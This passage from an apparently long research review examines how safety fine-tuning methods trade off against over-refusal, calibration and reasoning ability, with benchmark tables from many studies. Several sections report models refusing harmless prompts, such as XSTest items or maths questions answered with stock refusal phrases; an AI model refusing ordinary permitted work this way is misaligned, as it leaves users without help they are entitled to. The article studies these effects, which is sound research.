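| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, Mistral-7B | 13.0 | 61.7 | 49.0 | 7.5 → 10.9 |
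| Gupta and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 83.8 | 49.0 | 2.1 → 5.1 |
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 14.3 | 90.0 | 66.2 | 1.1 → 3.4 |
| Xue and colleagues, Llama-3, supervised | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 1.4 → 8.0 |
| Xue and colleagues, Llama-3, reinforcement learning | 16.8 | 98.5 | 57.1 | 8.2 → 25.3 |

Contrast examples reduced over-refusal in every case, but no model came close to its original rate. They also led the models to give more harmful answers. The increase looks small in percentage points, except in the last row, where it was 17 points, but the number of harmful answers more than doubled in four of the five rows.

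These harmless prompts may be artificial and unlike what most users write, but Gupta and colleagues also tested plain harmless requests. Llama-3-8B originally refused 4.5% of them. Training on harmful prompts alone raised the rate to 32.0%, and including the contrast examples lowered it to 14.3%, which is still about one request in seven. As a control, training the same model on ordinary harmless prompts left the rate at about 5%, so the extra refusals came from the safety data and not from LoRA training as such.

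How much safety the model loses depends on how closely the contrast examples resemble the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues used looser rewrites of their 248 prompts, refusals of ordinary conversational requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while the attack success rate fell from 8% to about 4%. Both measures search for stock refusal phrases, so they may miss a polite refusal in unusual words.

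A developer can therefore trade over-refusal against safety by adjusting the data, so comparing two methods at one arbitrary setting of each may be misleading. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which reduces over-refusal with an extra stage of contrastive training, makes a fairer comparison. Before comparing over-refusal, it adjusts the strength of SCANS, a rival method that steers the model's activations, until SCANS is about as safe as the other methods.

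Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made no such adjustment when they compared supplied answers with logit matching; they set each weight in their loss to 0 or 1. With β at 0.1, for example, supplied answers might still remove most of Mistral's harmful answers and cause far fewer false refusals. Without that experiment, it is unclear whether logit matching causes less over-refusal because it is a better training signal or only because it is a weaker one.

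## Do the methods make models overconfident?

No published study appears to report expected calibration error (ECE) or a Brier score for a model whose refusals were preserved by Safe LoRA, pruning, merging, a KL penalty or replay, so nobody knows whether these methods make models overconfident. Research on instruction training, ordinary fine-tuning and abstention gives some basis for predicting whether they do.

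### How to measure overconfidence

To compute ECE, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here bin m holds nₘ of the N answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, and 35 of them (70%) are right. It gives the other 50 with 60% confidence, and 30 of them (60%) are right. Then

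ECE = (50 ÷ 100) × 20 + (50 ÷ 100) × 0 = 10 points

which papers usually write as 0.10.

Now suppose further training changes none of the answers but raises the model's confidence in the second group to 90%. The model still gets 65 of the 100 questions right, so an accuracy test shows no change, but ECE rises to 25 points. Before this training, a user who checked every answer below 80% confidence would have caught 20 of the 35 mistakes, but afterwards the same rule would catch none of them.

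A model can also have an ECE of zero when its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This would happen if it got 65% of answers right and gave every answer 65% confidence. Researchers therefore often add the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Another useful measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Neither ECE nor the Brier score shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so a report should also give average confidence next to accuracy.

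### What instruction and preference training do

The aligned models that people fine-tune are often badly calibrated already. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all seven pairs, while accuracy rose in some and fell in others. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell only from 43.6% to 43.1%, but ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.45. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% in base models to over 90% in instruction-tuned models, which answered only about a third of the questions correctly.

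*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with free-text answers. The researchers put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and aligned models, and measured confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Between the base and aligned versions of Mistral-Nemo-12B, ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.264, and the number of wrong answers with at least 95% confidence rose from 56 to 560. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 47.6%. If confidence had not changed, that fall could have raised ECE by only about 0.10. ECE rose by almost 0.25, so the model must also have become more confident.

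The paper's accuracy figures are less reliable than its main finding. In the main results, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy falls from 55.3% to 45.6% with alignment, but an appendix gives separate scores for the two question sets that together imply a rise from about 39% to 51%. ECE rises steeply in both the main results and the appendix.

Huang and colleagues also followed one Llama-3.1-8B model whose developers had released a checkpoint after every stage of training. The base model gave 63 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. That number rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

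Part of the increase in confident errors comes from the prompt format. The base version of Llama-3-8B made 18 such errors. The aligned version made 637 with its usual chat format, but only 108 with plain questions like those given to the base model. By these figures, the chat format accounts for about 85% of the increase in Llama-3-8B and about half in Mistral-7B, although the paper attributes most of the increase to changes in the weights.

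These studies test instruction and preference training, not safety-preserving fine-tuning. They are relevant because most of the safety methods use the aligned model as their reference, and that model may be overconfident.

### Interpolation as a remedy

Hu and colleagues recovered some of the lost calibration by mixing the weights of the two versions of a model. In its simplest form, the mixture is

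mixed weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × aligned weights

The paper's main results use a version that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, which gives nearly the same outcome. These are the scores for Gemma-3-12B. A higher score on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful language, means a safer model.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval (%) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
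| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

The halfway mixture recovered about half of the lost calibration and was more accurate than either parent, but it lost all of the aligned model's advantage on ToxiGen. Even at λ = 0.9, the mixture lost about two-thirds of that advantage and recovered a fifth of the lost calibration. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on a set of reasoning tasks improved from 0.198 to 0.074 at λ = 0.9, but its IFEval score fell from 73% to 39%.

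Hu and colleagues warn that anyone using the technique needs to test safety thoroughly. They also write that no mixture is less safe than the base model, but all nine mixtures of Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly below it on ToxiGen, at 57.8 to 59.3 against 60.3. ToxiGen doesn't measure refusal of harmful requests in general, but these results make interpolation towards the base model an unpromising remedy for someone trying to preserve refusals.

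### What ordinary fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning can improve the calibration of an aligned model. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, chose four models that preference training had left overconfident. They trained each on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using LoRA on a compressed copy of the model, and tested it on 2,000 others. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.142 to 0.201 before this training and from 0.024 to 0.065 after it. For the Llama-3.1 model, ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.024, while accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.1%.

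The paper calls this "calibration-aware fine-tuning", but the version with the lowest ECE is ordinary training on the correct answers. The researchers left out an explicit calibration term because it made little difference. They needed it only for a more intensive version that also trained on the text of the questions. That version raised the Llama model's accuracy to 83.4%, with an ECE of 0.090.

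In other experiments, fine-tuning made models overconfident, especially when they already knew the material. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trained an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on science questions, varying the share that it could already answer. With familiar questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising until it averaged over 85% for both right and wrong answers. With unfamiliar questions, confidence and accuracy rose together, and AUROC reached 0.85 instead of 0.77. Restraining confidence only on familiar examples reduced ECE by 65% on multiple-choice tasks compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

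If this holds generally, models are likely to be overconfident on some tasks commonly used in safety papers, such as SST-2, which aligned models can often do before fine-tuning.

Small datasets are another risk. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) attributes overconfidence after fine-tuning partly to overfitting on them. The method replaces LoRA's fixed matrices with probability distributions, so that sampling the weights repeatedly gives an estimate of the model's uncertainty. This reduced ECE by up to 84% and required about 1.2 times the training resources.

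LoRA itself doesn't seem to be the main cause of overconfidence. *HypeLoRA* (2026) reports that LoRA gave RoBERTa-large, an older language model, better calibration than full fine-tuning on two language tasks and worse on two others. In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026), expected calibration error stayed above 0.50 even after full fine-tuning.

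*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows why ECE alone can mislead. In one run with RoBERTa, LoRA had an average confidence of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.149, while full fine-tuning had an average confidence of 0.96 and an ECE of 0.018. LoRA's higher ECE probably reflects underconfidence rather than overconfidence.

### Forgetting to say "I don't know"

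The closest evidence on the safety methods themselves comes from tests of abstention, which is when a model admits that it doesn't know. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) taught two aligned models a set of invented facts and then asked them questions that nobody could answer. The methods they tested include EWC and replay, which other researchers use to preserve refusals. The table gives the percentage of responses that human judges accepted as admitting ignorance.

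| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LoRA | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| EWC | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| Replay | 80.6 | 63.9 |
| SEAT | 95.4 | 100.0 |

All these models reproduced the new facts almost perfectly, so a test of task learning would not have revealed any problem. Replay worked much better than EWC but was unreliable. With replay, Llama admitted ignorance only 49% of the time on another set of invented facts.

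SEAT freezes most of the weights, chosen at random, and adds a KL penalty on copies of the training examples with the names changed. On Llama, the penalty alone preserved abstention in 63% of cases and freezing alone in 81%. A KL penalty can therefore help preserve abstention, at least when it covers similar facts that the model hasn't learned. The models still recalled 99% of familiar facts on average, so SEAT hadn't simply made them abstain more often.

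In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the fine-tuned model's activations. This suggests that fine-tuning had damaged mainly the expression of uncertainty. They tried to repair the damage after fine-tuning with a method much like IRR, applied to neurons that matter for admitting ignorance but not for the task.

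After the repair, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on its task fell only slightly, from 30.7% to 30.3%. On questions about nonexistent concepts, the gap between its refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions widened from 14 to 36 percentage points, but on questions with false premises, the gap narrowed from 23 to 18 points.

A replay baseline in the same study shows how over-refusal can be mistaken for honesty. Its F1 score for spotting questions about nonexistent concepts was 67%, up from 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it refused unanswerable questions only 1.4 percentage points more often than answerable ones. A model that refused every question would also score 67% if half of them were unanswerable.

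### Predictions for the safety methods

Abstention on unanswerable questions is only one part of calibration, so the following are predictions, not findings.

**Projection and weight repair** should bring back some of the aligned model's miscalibration, because they undo part of what fine-tuning changed. If a projection deleted most of the fine-tuning update from Xiao and colleagues' Llama model, ECE could climb from 0.02 back towards 0.20 while accuracy fell by less than two points, so the change could easily go unnoticed. But where fine-tuning has made a model overconfident on familiar material, the same repair could improve calibration.

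The effect of **merging** is harder to predict. Hu and colleagues found a benefit from moving towards a model with less alignment training, whereas *SafeMERGE* blends in a model with more of it.

**Pruning** could improve or worsen calibration. Antidote deletes weights that carry strong signals, which may narrow the gaps between the scores of competing answers and so lower confidence. It also lowers accuracy, so the change in ECE would depend on whether confidence or accuracy falls more.

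**A KL penalty** should limit further drift but preserve any overconfidence already in the aligned model. In preference training, which has a similar penalty, Huang and colleagues found that cutting the penalty to a quarter of its strength raised Mistral-7B's ECE only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.389. A weak penalty may also do little on familiar material, since it lets confidence rise almost to certainty when the aligned model already finds the answer plausible. PACT penalizes changes only on words typical of refusals, so it should have less effect on confidence in task answers.

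**Replay** may or may not make models overconfident. Wang and colleagues found that training on familiar questions inflates confidence, and training on supplied refusals that the model would have given anyway resembles this. Matching the original logits should avoid the problem on the stored examples, but would also preserve the original model's confidence in its mistaken refusals.

### The missing experiment

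A good test would start with one case where ordinary fine-tuning clearly improves calibration and one where it clearly worsens it. The setup used by Xiao and colleagues provides the first, and fine-tuning on questions the model already answers correctly should provide the second. Researchers would then apply each safety method to both cases, at settings that give similar attack success rates, and repeat every run with several seeds.

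A test of each method would compare three models: the aligned model, the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model fine-tuned with the safety method. If a repair restores the aligned model's miscalibration, the repaired model's expected calibration error (ECE) should move towards the aligned model's, rising if ordinary fine-tuning had lowered it and falling if ordinary fine-tuning had raised it. If a KL penalty prevents drift, ECE should stay near the aligned model's throughout training.

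The measurements should include accuracy, average confidence, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, on both the new task and unrelated questions. A mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions would test abstention. The prompt format must stay the same because it strongly affected the Llama and Mistral models' confidence.

Researchers should also check whether temperature scaling removes any damage. It divides a model's raw scores by one number, chosen using a set of labelled questions, before converting them to probabilities. This doesn't change which answer scores highest, and it doesn't affect refusals if developers use it only to report confidence. Xiao and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced their Llama model's ECE from 0.195 to 0.113, so it may be only a partial fix.

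The test sets need to be fairly large, because even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.02 by chance on 2,000 questions spread evenly over ten bins, and a higher ECE on a smaller set. On multiple-choice tests, though, measuring ECE takes almost no extra computation if the scoring software already calculates a probability for every option.

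## How much general knowledge and reasoning can a safety method remove?

Researchers have tested how some safety methods affect general knowledge and reasoning, but not how they affect calibration. Most of the evidence is on methods that harden a model before fine-tuning, or on safety training added after a model has learned to reason. The losses range from almost nothing to nearly the whole score. Some of the worst scores come from models that had stopped giving usable answers, so those scores don't measure how much the models still know.

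### Five hardening methods on one benchmark

Papers on hardening measure utility in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested hardened models on the same 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. Most questions have ten options, so guessing earns about 10%. The table's results for CRL and TAR are for weights released by the methods' developers. Hossain and colleagues hardened the other models themselves, mostly with the original papers' settings.

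| Method | How it hardens the model | Model | MMLU-Pro before (%) | MMLU-Pro after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | Makes the internal representations of harmful prompts alike, so that the model can't answer them in detail | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | About 45 | About 45 |
| Booster | Limits how much one step of harmful fine-tuning would help the model give harmful answers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | About 45 | About 31 |
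| TAR | Simulates many steps of harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the model would still refuse afterwards | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | About 45 | About 18 |
| CTRL | Rewrites the training examples as more predictable text, since safe answers tend to be predictable | Llama-3-8B, base and instruct | 38–46 | 7–9 |
| T-Vaccine | Works like Vaccine, but only in the layers that matter most for safety | Llama-3-8B, base and instruct | 38–46 | 7–9 |

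CRL removed almost none of the model's score above guessing, while TAR removed about three-quarters of it. The standard error with 560 questions is about two points, so TAR's loss is too large to be due to chance.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. According to Hossain and colleagues, TAR's developers had already reported a drop in accuracy on the original MMLU, from 67.3% to 54.7%. The drop removed about 30% of the score above guessing, a much smaller share than on the harder test. But the TAR paper covers two uses, teaching refusal and removing knowledge about weapons, and these figures may not come from the same version of the model.

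### Format failure and lost knowledge

To score a point on MMLU-Pro, a model has to pick the right option and state it in a form that a program recognizes. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) describes a procedure in which the model first gets five worked examples from the same discipline. A program then searches the model's reply for "answer is" followed by a letter, and picks an option at random if it finds none.

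Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C, "the mitochondrion", and the model writes only "the mitochondrion". The grading program will probably mark this wrong, although the model knows the answer. A clearer prompt or a little fine-tuning may fix this kind of format failure. A model that has lost the knowledge will choose wrongly however the question is worded and whoever grades the reply, and it has to be taught the knowledge again. Both failures are losses for a customer whose software reads the model's output.

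TAR made the model worse at both answering correctly and following the answer format. The prompt asked for a letter, which the original model always gave, but the hardened model omitted it in 22% of its replies. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the replies instead of a program, TAR's score rose from 18% to 24%. (Their main text attributes eight points of the drop to format, but these figures give six.) If all the extra points came from replies without a letter, about 27% of those replies were correct, compared with 23% of the replies with one, so the program had not missed a large number of correct answers. Even with the more lenient grading, TAR had removed 60% of the original model's score above guessing.

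The CTRL and T-Vaccine scores are harder to interpret because they are slightly below the guessing rate. The CTRL model repeated the answer to one of the worked examples instead of answering the question. A model that does this will be right about one time in ten by luck, regardless of how much knowledge it retains.

Leaving out the worked examples didn't help. The CTRL model still scored 8%, and some of its replies just repeated the word "assistant" or the list of options. About a fifth of all its replies contained phrases such as "Rewritten response", left over from the instructions for rewriting the training data. The T-Vaccine model scored 7% without examples. It refused many of the questions and got others wrong, so its low score is partly due to over-refusal.

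CTRL's rewriting probably did not cause the collapse. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data, without the rewriting, led to the same copying and scored even lower without examples, at 3%. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the training settings or the data need changing. They had already cut training from 50 passes to five because 50 caused severe forgetting.

The utility tests that the methods' developers used would have missed these losses. On the helpfulness scale from the CTRL paper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored about the same after CTRL hardening as before. T-Vaccine's developers measured utility only after fine-tuning the hardened model on a task. When Hossain and colleagues repeated one of those experiments with Llama-2-7B, the model reached 91.2% on its task, close to the published 92.4%.

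### Better settings reduce the loss

Some of the loss comes from poor settings. Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for Booster and TAR-V, a simplified version of TAR that simulates one training step instead of 64. For each of three models, they kept the settings that left the model least harmful after a fixed run of harmful fine-tuning.

In five of the six cases, the tuned method lost less MMLU-Pro accuracy than the default. Booster's loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 14 points to 8, and TAR-V's loss on the base model fell from 13 points to 7. If tuning made no difference, the tuned method would still do better in at least five of six cases about one time in nine, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

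The search did not consider general ability when choosing settings. A search that did might find settings that reduce it even less. That improvement is needed, because an eight-point loss is still almost a quarter of the margin by which Llama's score exceeds chance.

### Is MMLU-Pro enough?

Hossain and colleagues defend their use of a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, with data from 48 model-attack combinations. In 28 of these, the attack lowered the MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%. Scores on each of four other tests also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of those 28 cases. The tests covered instruction following (IFEval), conversation (MT-Bench), maths (Minerva-Math) and coding (LiveBench-Coding).

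This supports using MMLU-Pro as a warning sign of broad damage, but the data come from models damaged by attacks, and hardening may cause a different kind of damage. CTRL may be a counterexample, since it ruined the MMLU-Pro score but left the helpfulness score about the same.

The percentages also apply only when MMLU-Pro falls. A method could leave MMLU-Pro unchanged and still harm something else, so CRL's good result doesn't prove that it does no harm. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, did not correlate with MMLU-Pro scores. The TamperBench software also includes XSTest, but the paper reports no over-refusal rates for the hardened models. Apart from the T-Vaccine experiment with Llama-2-7B, it also doesn't report how well these models learn a new task, which is what most customers would want them for.

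### Safety training after reasoning training

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Fine-tuning a model to do this can weaken its refusals, as other fine-tuning can. A developer can then add another round of safety training, and *Safety Tax* measured how that affects the new reasoning ability.

The experiments used three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: s1.1, LIMO and a DeepSeek model. All three were built from the same Qwen model. The researchers trained each on one of two sets of 1,000 harmful requests, making five passes through the data and updating all the weights. DirectRefusal follows each request with the same short thought and a refusal. SafeChain's answers include long reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek model.

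These are the results for s1.1, in per cent. AIME24 and MATH500 contain competition maths, and GPQA science questions.

| Stage of training | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
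| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training had added 22.6 points to the average, and the model kept 69% of that gain after SafeChain. DirectRefusal erased the whole gain and left the model eight points below the original Qwen, though it also made the model by far the safest of the four. The AIME24 drop from 40% to 30% is only three problems out of 30, but the MATH500 result alone shows that DirectRefusal caused a large loss.

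The paper tested the other two models only on GPQA, where DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only one point (two questions), but reduced its harmfulness rate only from 50.7% to 42.1%. With SafeChain, LIMO's GPQA score fell by eight points and its harmfulness rate rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The paper says that either dataset can significantly improve safety, but for LIMO only DirectRefusal did so.

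### Rewriting the safety data

The DeepSeek model lost little capability, and SafeChain's answers came from a related DeepSeek model. This led the researchers to suggest that safety data reduces capability less when it resembles what the model would write itself.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. In their method, DGR, the model due for safety training first rewrites the reasoning and answers in its own words. A filter rejects rewrites that are too long or comment on the instructions, and DGR uses the original text instead. Safety training then proceeds as usual.

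The main tests used three safety datasets and s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the model above. The answers in STAR-1 contain reasoning based on written safety policies, and those in R1-ACT follow a fixed sequence of steps for judging whether a request is harmful. The reasoning score is the average of GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, except that AIME24 replaces MMLU-Pro for the 32B model. All figures are percentages.

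| Model and safety data | Reasoning before | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe answers, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 → 96.3 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 → 98.1 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 → 98.4 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 97.0 → 93.9 |

Rewriting reduced the capability loss every time and barely affected safety. On the small model, it recovered about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal and more than half of that from R1-ACT, but only a fifth of that from STAR-1. The small model still ended 9 to 16 points below its original score.

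The average doesn't show some strange results on MMLU-Pro. With STAR-1, rewriting the data lowered that score from 11.0% to 7.6%, although the other three scores rose. With R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3% without rewriting. These scores are too far below the guessing rate to be bad luck over 12,032 questions, so the models must often have failed to give a usable answer.

Reasoning training had already halved the MMLU-Pro score, from 57.4% to 28.7%, while raising MATH500 from 19.2% to 81.4%. One possible cause of the drop is the 5,000-token limit on thinking and answering combined. A model that thinks at length may run out of tokens before it answers, and then even a lenient judge would give it no credit. Xie and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

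Refusals may account for another part of the loss. Models trained on DirectRefusal or STAR-1 refused about half of XSTest's safe prompts and relied heavily on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". Xie and colleagues use this reliance on stock phrases to explain why the trained models' MATH500 answers bore so little resemblance to the original model's. A model that answers a maths problem with a stock refusal, as one of Xue and colleagues' models did on nearly all of GSM8K, is marked wrong even if it can still do the maths. Counting the refusals among the MATH500 answers would show whether they explain part of the loss.

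Two further experiments with DirectRefusal support the idea that familiar data does less damage. As the number of original examples grew from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. With the total fixed at 600, rewriting all of the examples instead of none raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include a run with 600 original examples, but accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other, so single runs may vary by more than ten points, though the gain from rewriting is much larger.

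Xie and colleagues also report that models lost more reasoning ability when their MATH500 answers drifted further from the original model's. This is weak evidence about the cause of the loss, because a model that starts getting maths problems wrong will give different answers. A better measure would compare the training data with the model before training.

### Is the data the whole explanation?

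Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *ThinkSafe*. Their method has the model write its own safety data. They tell the model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, keep the replies that a safety judge accepts, and train the model on them with that instruction removed. The data also includes the model's normal answers to harmless prompts. It had a perplexity of 1.55 under Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, so it was much closer to what the model would normally write.

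Training a model on safety data it had written itself usually reduced its reasoning scores only slightly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B averaged 67.7% on four reasoning tests before safety training, 67.6% after training on its own data and 62.9% after DirectRefusal. But when Qwen3-1.7B trained on data written by a DeepSeek model of similar size, its reasoning average fell by 22.6 points.

But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, even DirectRefusal did little harm to some models' reasoning. Qwen3-4B's reasoning average fell from 74.5% to 74.3%, a far smaller drop than in *Safety Tax*. DirectRefusal also improved safety much less than it did there, lowering the harmfulness rate on HarmBench only from 38% to 33%. It still made the model refuse 32% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 0.8%.

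Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, repeated the ThinkSafe method while training all of the model's weights. The two studies tested Qwen3-0.6B somewhat differently, so the changes within each row are more informative than the absolute figures. All figures are percentages.

| ThinkSafe on Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | MATH500 | Harmfulness rate, HarmBench |
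|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (Lee and colleagues) | 72.5 → 72.4 | 71.7 → 70.7 | 68.4 → 40.4 |
| Full fine-tuning (Fu and colleagues) | 79.1 → 69.8 | 75.7 → 62.3 | 83.2 → 7.6 |

With LoRA, the model kept nearly all its maths ability but still gave many harmful answers. Full fine-tuning made it much safer but lowered its MATH500 score by 13 points, even though the model had written the training data itself. So it seems to matter how much the model changes in training, as well as who wrote the data.

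One result suggests that a model can avoid this trade-off. Xie and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a compressed copy of s1.1-7B on their rewritten DirectRefusal data. The share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and the reasoning average from 57.8% to 59.2%. The comparison run with the original data is suspicious, because its scores on three safety tests and two reasoning tests are identical to the model's scores before fine-tuning. Either that training did nothing or the researchers tested the wrong model. The result with the rewritten data needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

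Fu and colleagues blame part of the remaining loss on training with fixed texts, even texts the model wrote itself. In OPSA, their alternative, the model writes a fresh reply at each training step, and a frozen copy of the model, given a safety instruction, provides target probabilities for every token. OPSA scored three points higher than ThinkSafe on maths, science and coding, averaged over five models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh replies, because OPSA also used a safety instruction chosen from 30 candidates for how well it turned unsafe answers into safe ones.

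OPSA didn't remove the loss for the smallest model. Qwen3-0.6B's MATH500 score fell by almost 12 points, although steady coding scores kept the drop in its average to four. Qwen3-8B's average fell by at most one point with any method in the study. Size alone doesn't protect a model, given the loss in s1.1-32B, but that model was also trained at five times the learning rate and only on harmful requests, whereas Fu and colleagues included harmless ones.

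The newest of these studies, *SAVeR²*, also tests factual knowledge. It compares earlier approaches with a reinforcement-learning method that trains on reasoning problems alongside the safety data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B averaged 65.5% on maths, coding and MMLU before safety training, 61.5% after STAR-1 and 64.8% after SAVeR². STAR-1 lowered the MMLU score from 48.6% to 43.9%, while SAVeR² raised it to 50.4%.

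The paper says that SAVeR² effectively eliminates the safety tax, but this claim fits the average score better than the individual scores. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the same model fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Those percentages suggest a test of 166 problems, so the six-point drop could be due to chance. The paper also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The main results include no maths or coding scores for that model, although its developers had trained it for reasoning.

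## Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Safety methods cause some models to lose almost nothing of what they had learned and others to lose most of it. Some researchers think fine-tuning inherently creates a conflict between safety and capability. Others blame poor training settings, or constraints that block far more learning than safety requires. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes a "fundamental trade-off" in existing defences, which reduce utility, need extra data or restore too little safety. But it presents this as a reason to look for a better defence, so its use of "fundamental" does not necessarily mean that the trade-off is unavoidable.

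### What the theory proves

Chen and colleagues measure safety and capability by loss. The safety gap Gₛ is a model's average loss on the original safety data minus the lowest possible loss. The capability gap G_f is the same quantity for the task data, and smaller is better for both.

One of their two strategies trains on task data and safety data together, with λ as the weight on the safety loss. The original safety data may be unavailable, so the strategy uses a substitute. The two main bounds are

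Gₛ = O(1 ÷ λ) + O(mismatch between substitute and original safety data)

G_f ≤ λ × Σ D(x) × KL(safety answers to x ‖ task answers to x)

O(…) means "at most a constant times". The mismatch covers both the prompts and the answers. The sum runs over prompts x that occur in both the safety data and the task data, and D(x) is the share of the safety data with that prompt.

Suppose 2% of the safety prompts also occur in the task data. Responses to these shared prompts are refusals 90% of the time in the safety data and 10% of the time in the task data. The KL divergence is about 1.76, and with λ = 0.5 the capability gap is at most 0.018. A larger λ tightens the safety bound but loosens the capability bound.

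These are upper bounds, so they limit the cost without proving that there is one. If the two datasets share no prompts, the sum is empty and the capability gap is zero. The proof relies on the strong assumption that a single model can give the task's answers to task prompts and the safety answers to all others, without interference. It also assumes that no answer's log probability is extremely low. Real models use the same weights for both kinds of prompt, so they may lose capability even without overlap.

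The other strategy keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model's. Its bounds are

Gₛ(fine-tuned) ≤ Gₛ(aligned) + Lε

G_f(fine-tuned) ≤ G_f(aligned) − ‖g‖² ÷ 2S

L is the limit on how fast the safety loss can change near the aligned model. The gradient g is the direction in which the task loss rises fastest, and S is the limit on how fast g can change. The strategy needs no safety data, but both losses must be smooth near the aligned model.

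The capability bound can't hold for every ε, because it would guarantee the same improvement even when ε is zero and the model can't change. The proof uses a step of length ‖g‖ ÷ S, which is allowed only if ε is at least that large. For a smaller ε, the same argument shows an improvement of at least ε‖g‖ − Sε² ÷ 2, which shrinks to zero as the constraint tightens.

Chen and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset, and measured safety by the loss on Orca rather than by refusals. As the theory predicts, a substitute dataset worked better when its answers came from GPT-4, which also wrote Orca's answers, than when they came from an older model given the same prompts. Increasing λ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced the loss on Orca and raised the loss on the task. These results are evidence about forgetting in general, and refusals may behave differently.

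### How much do better training settings help?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the damage. They varied the learning rate (the size of each training step), the batch size (the number of examples used for each step) and gradient accumulation (combining several batches into one step). They added training passes where the new settings slowed learning.

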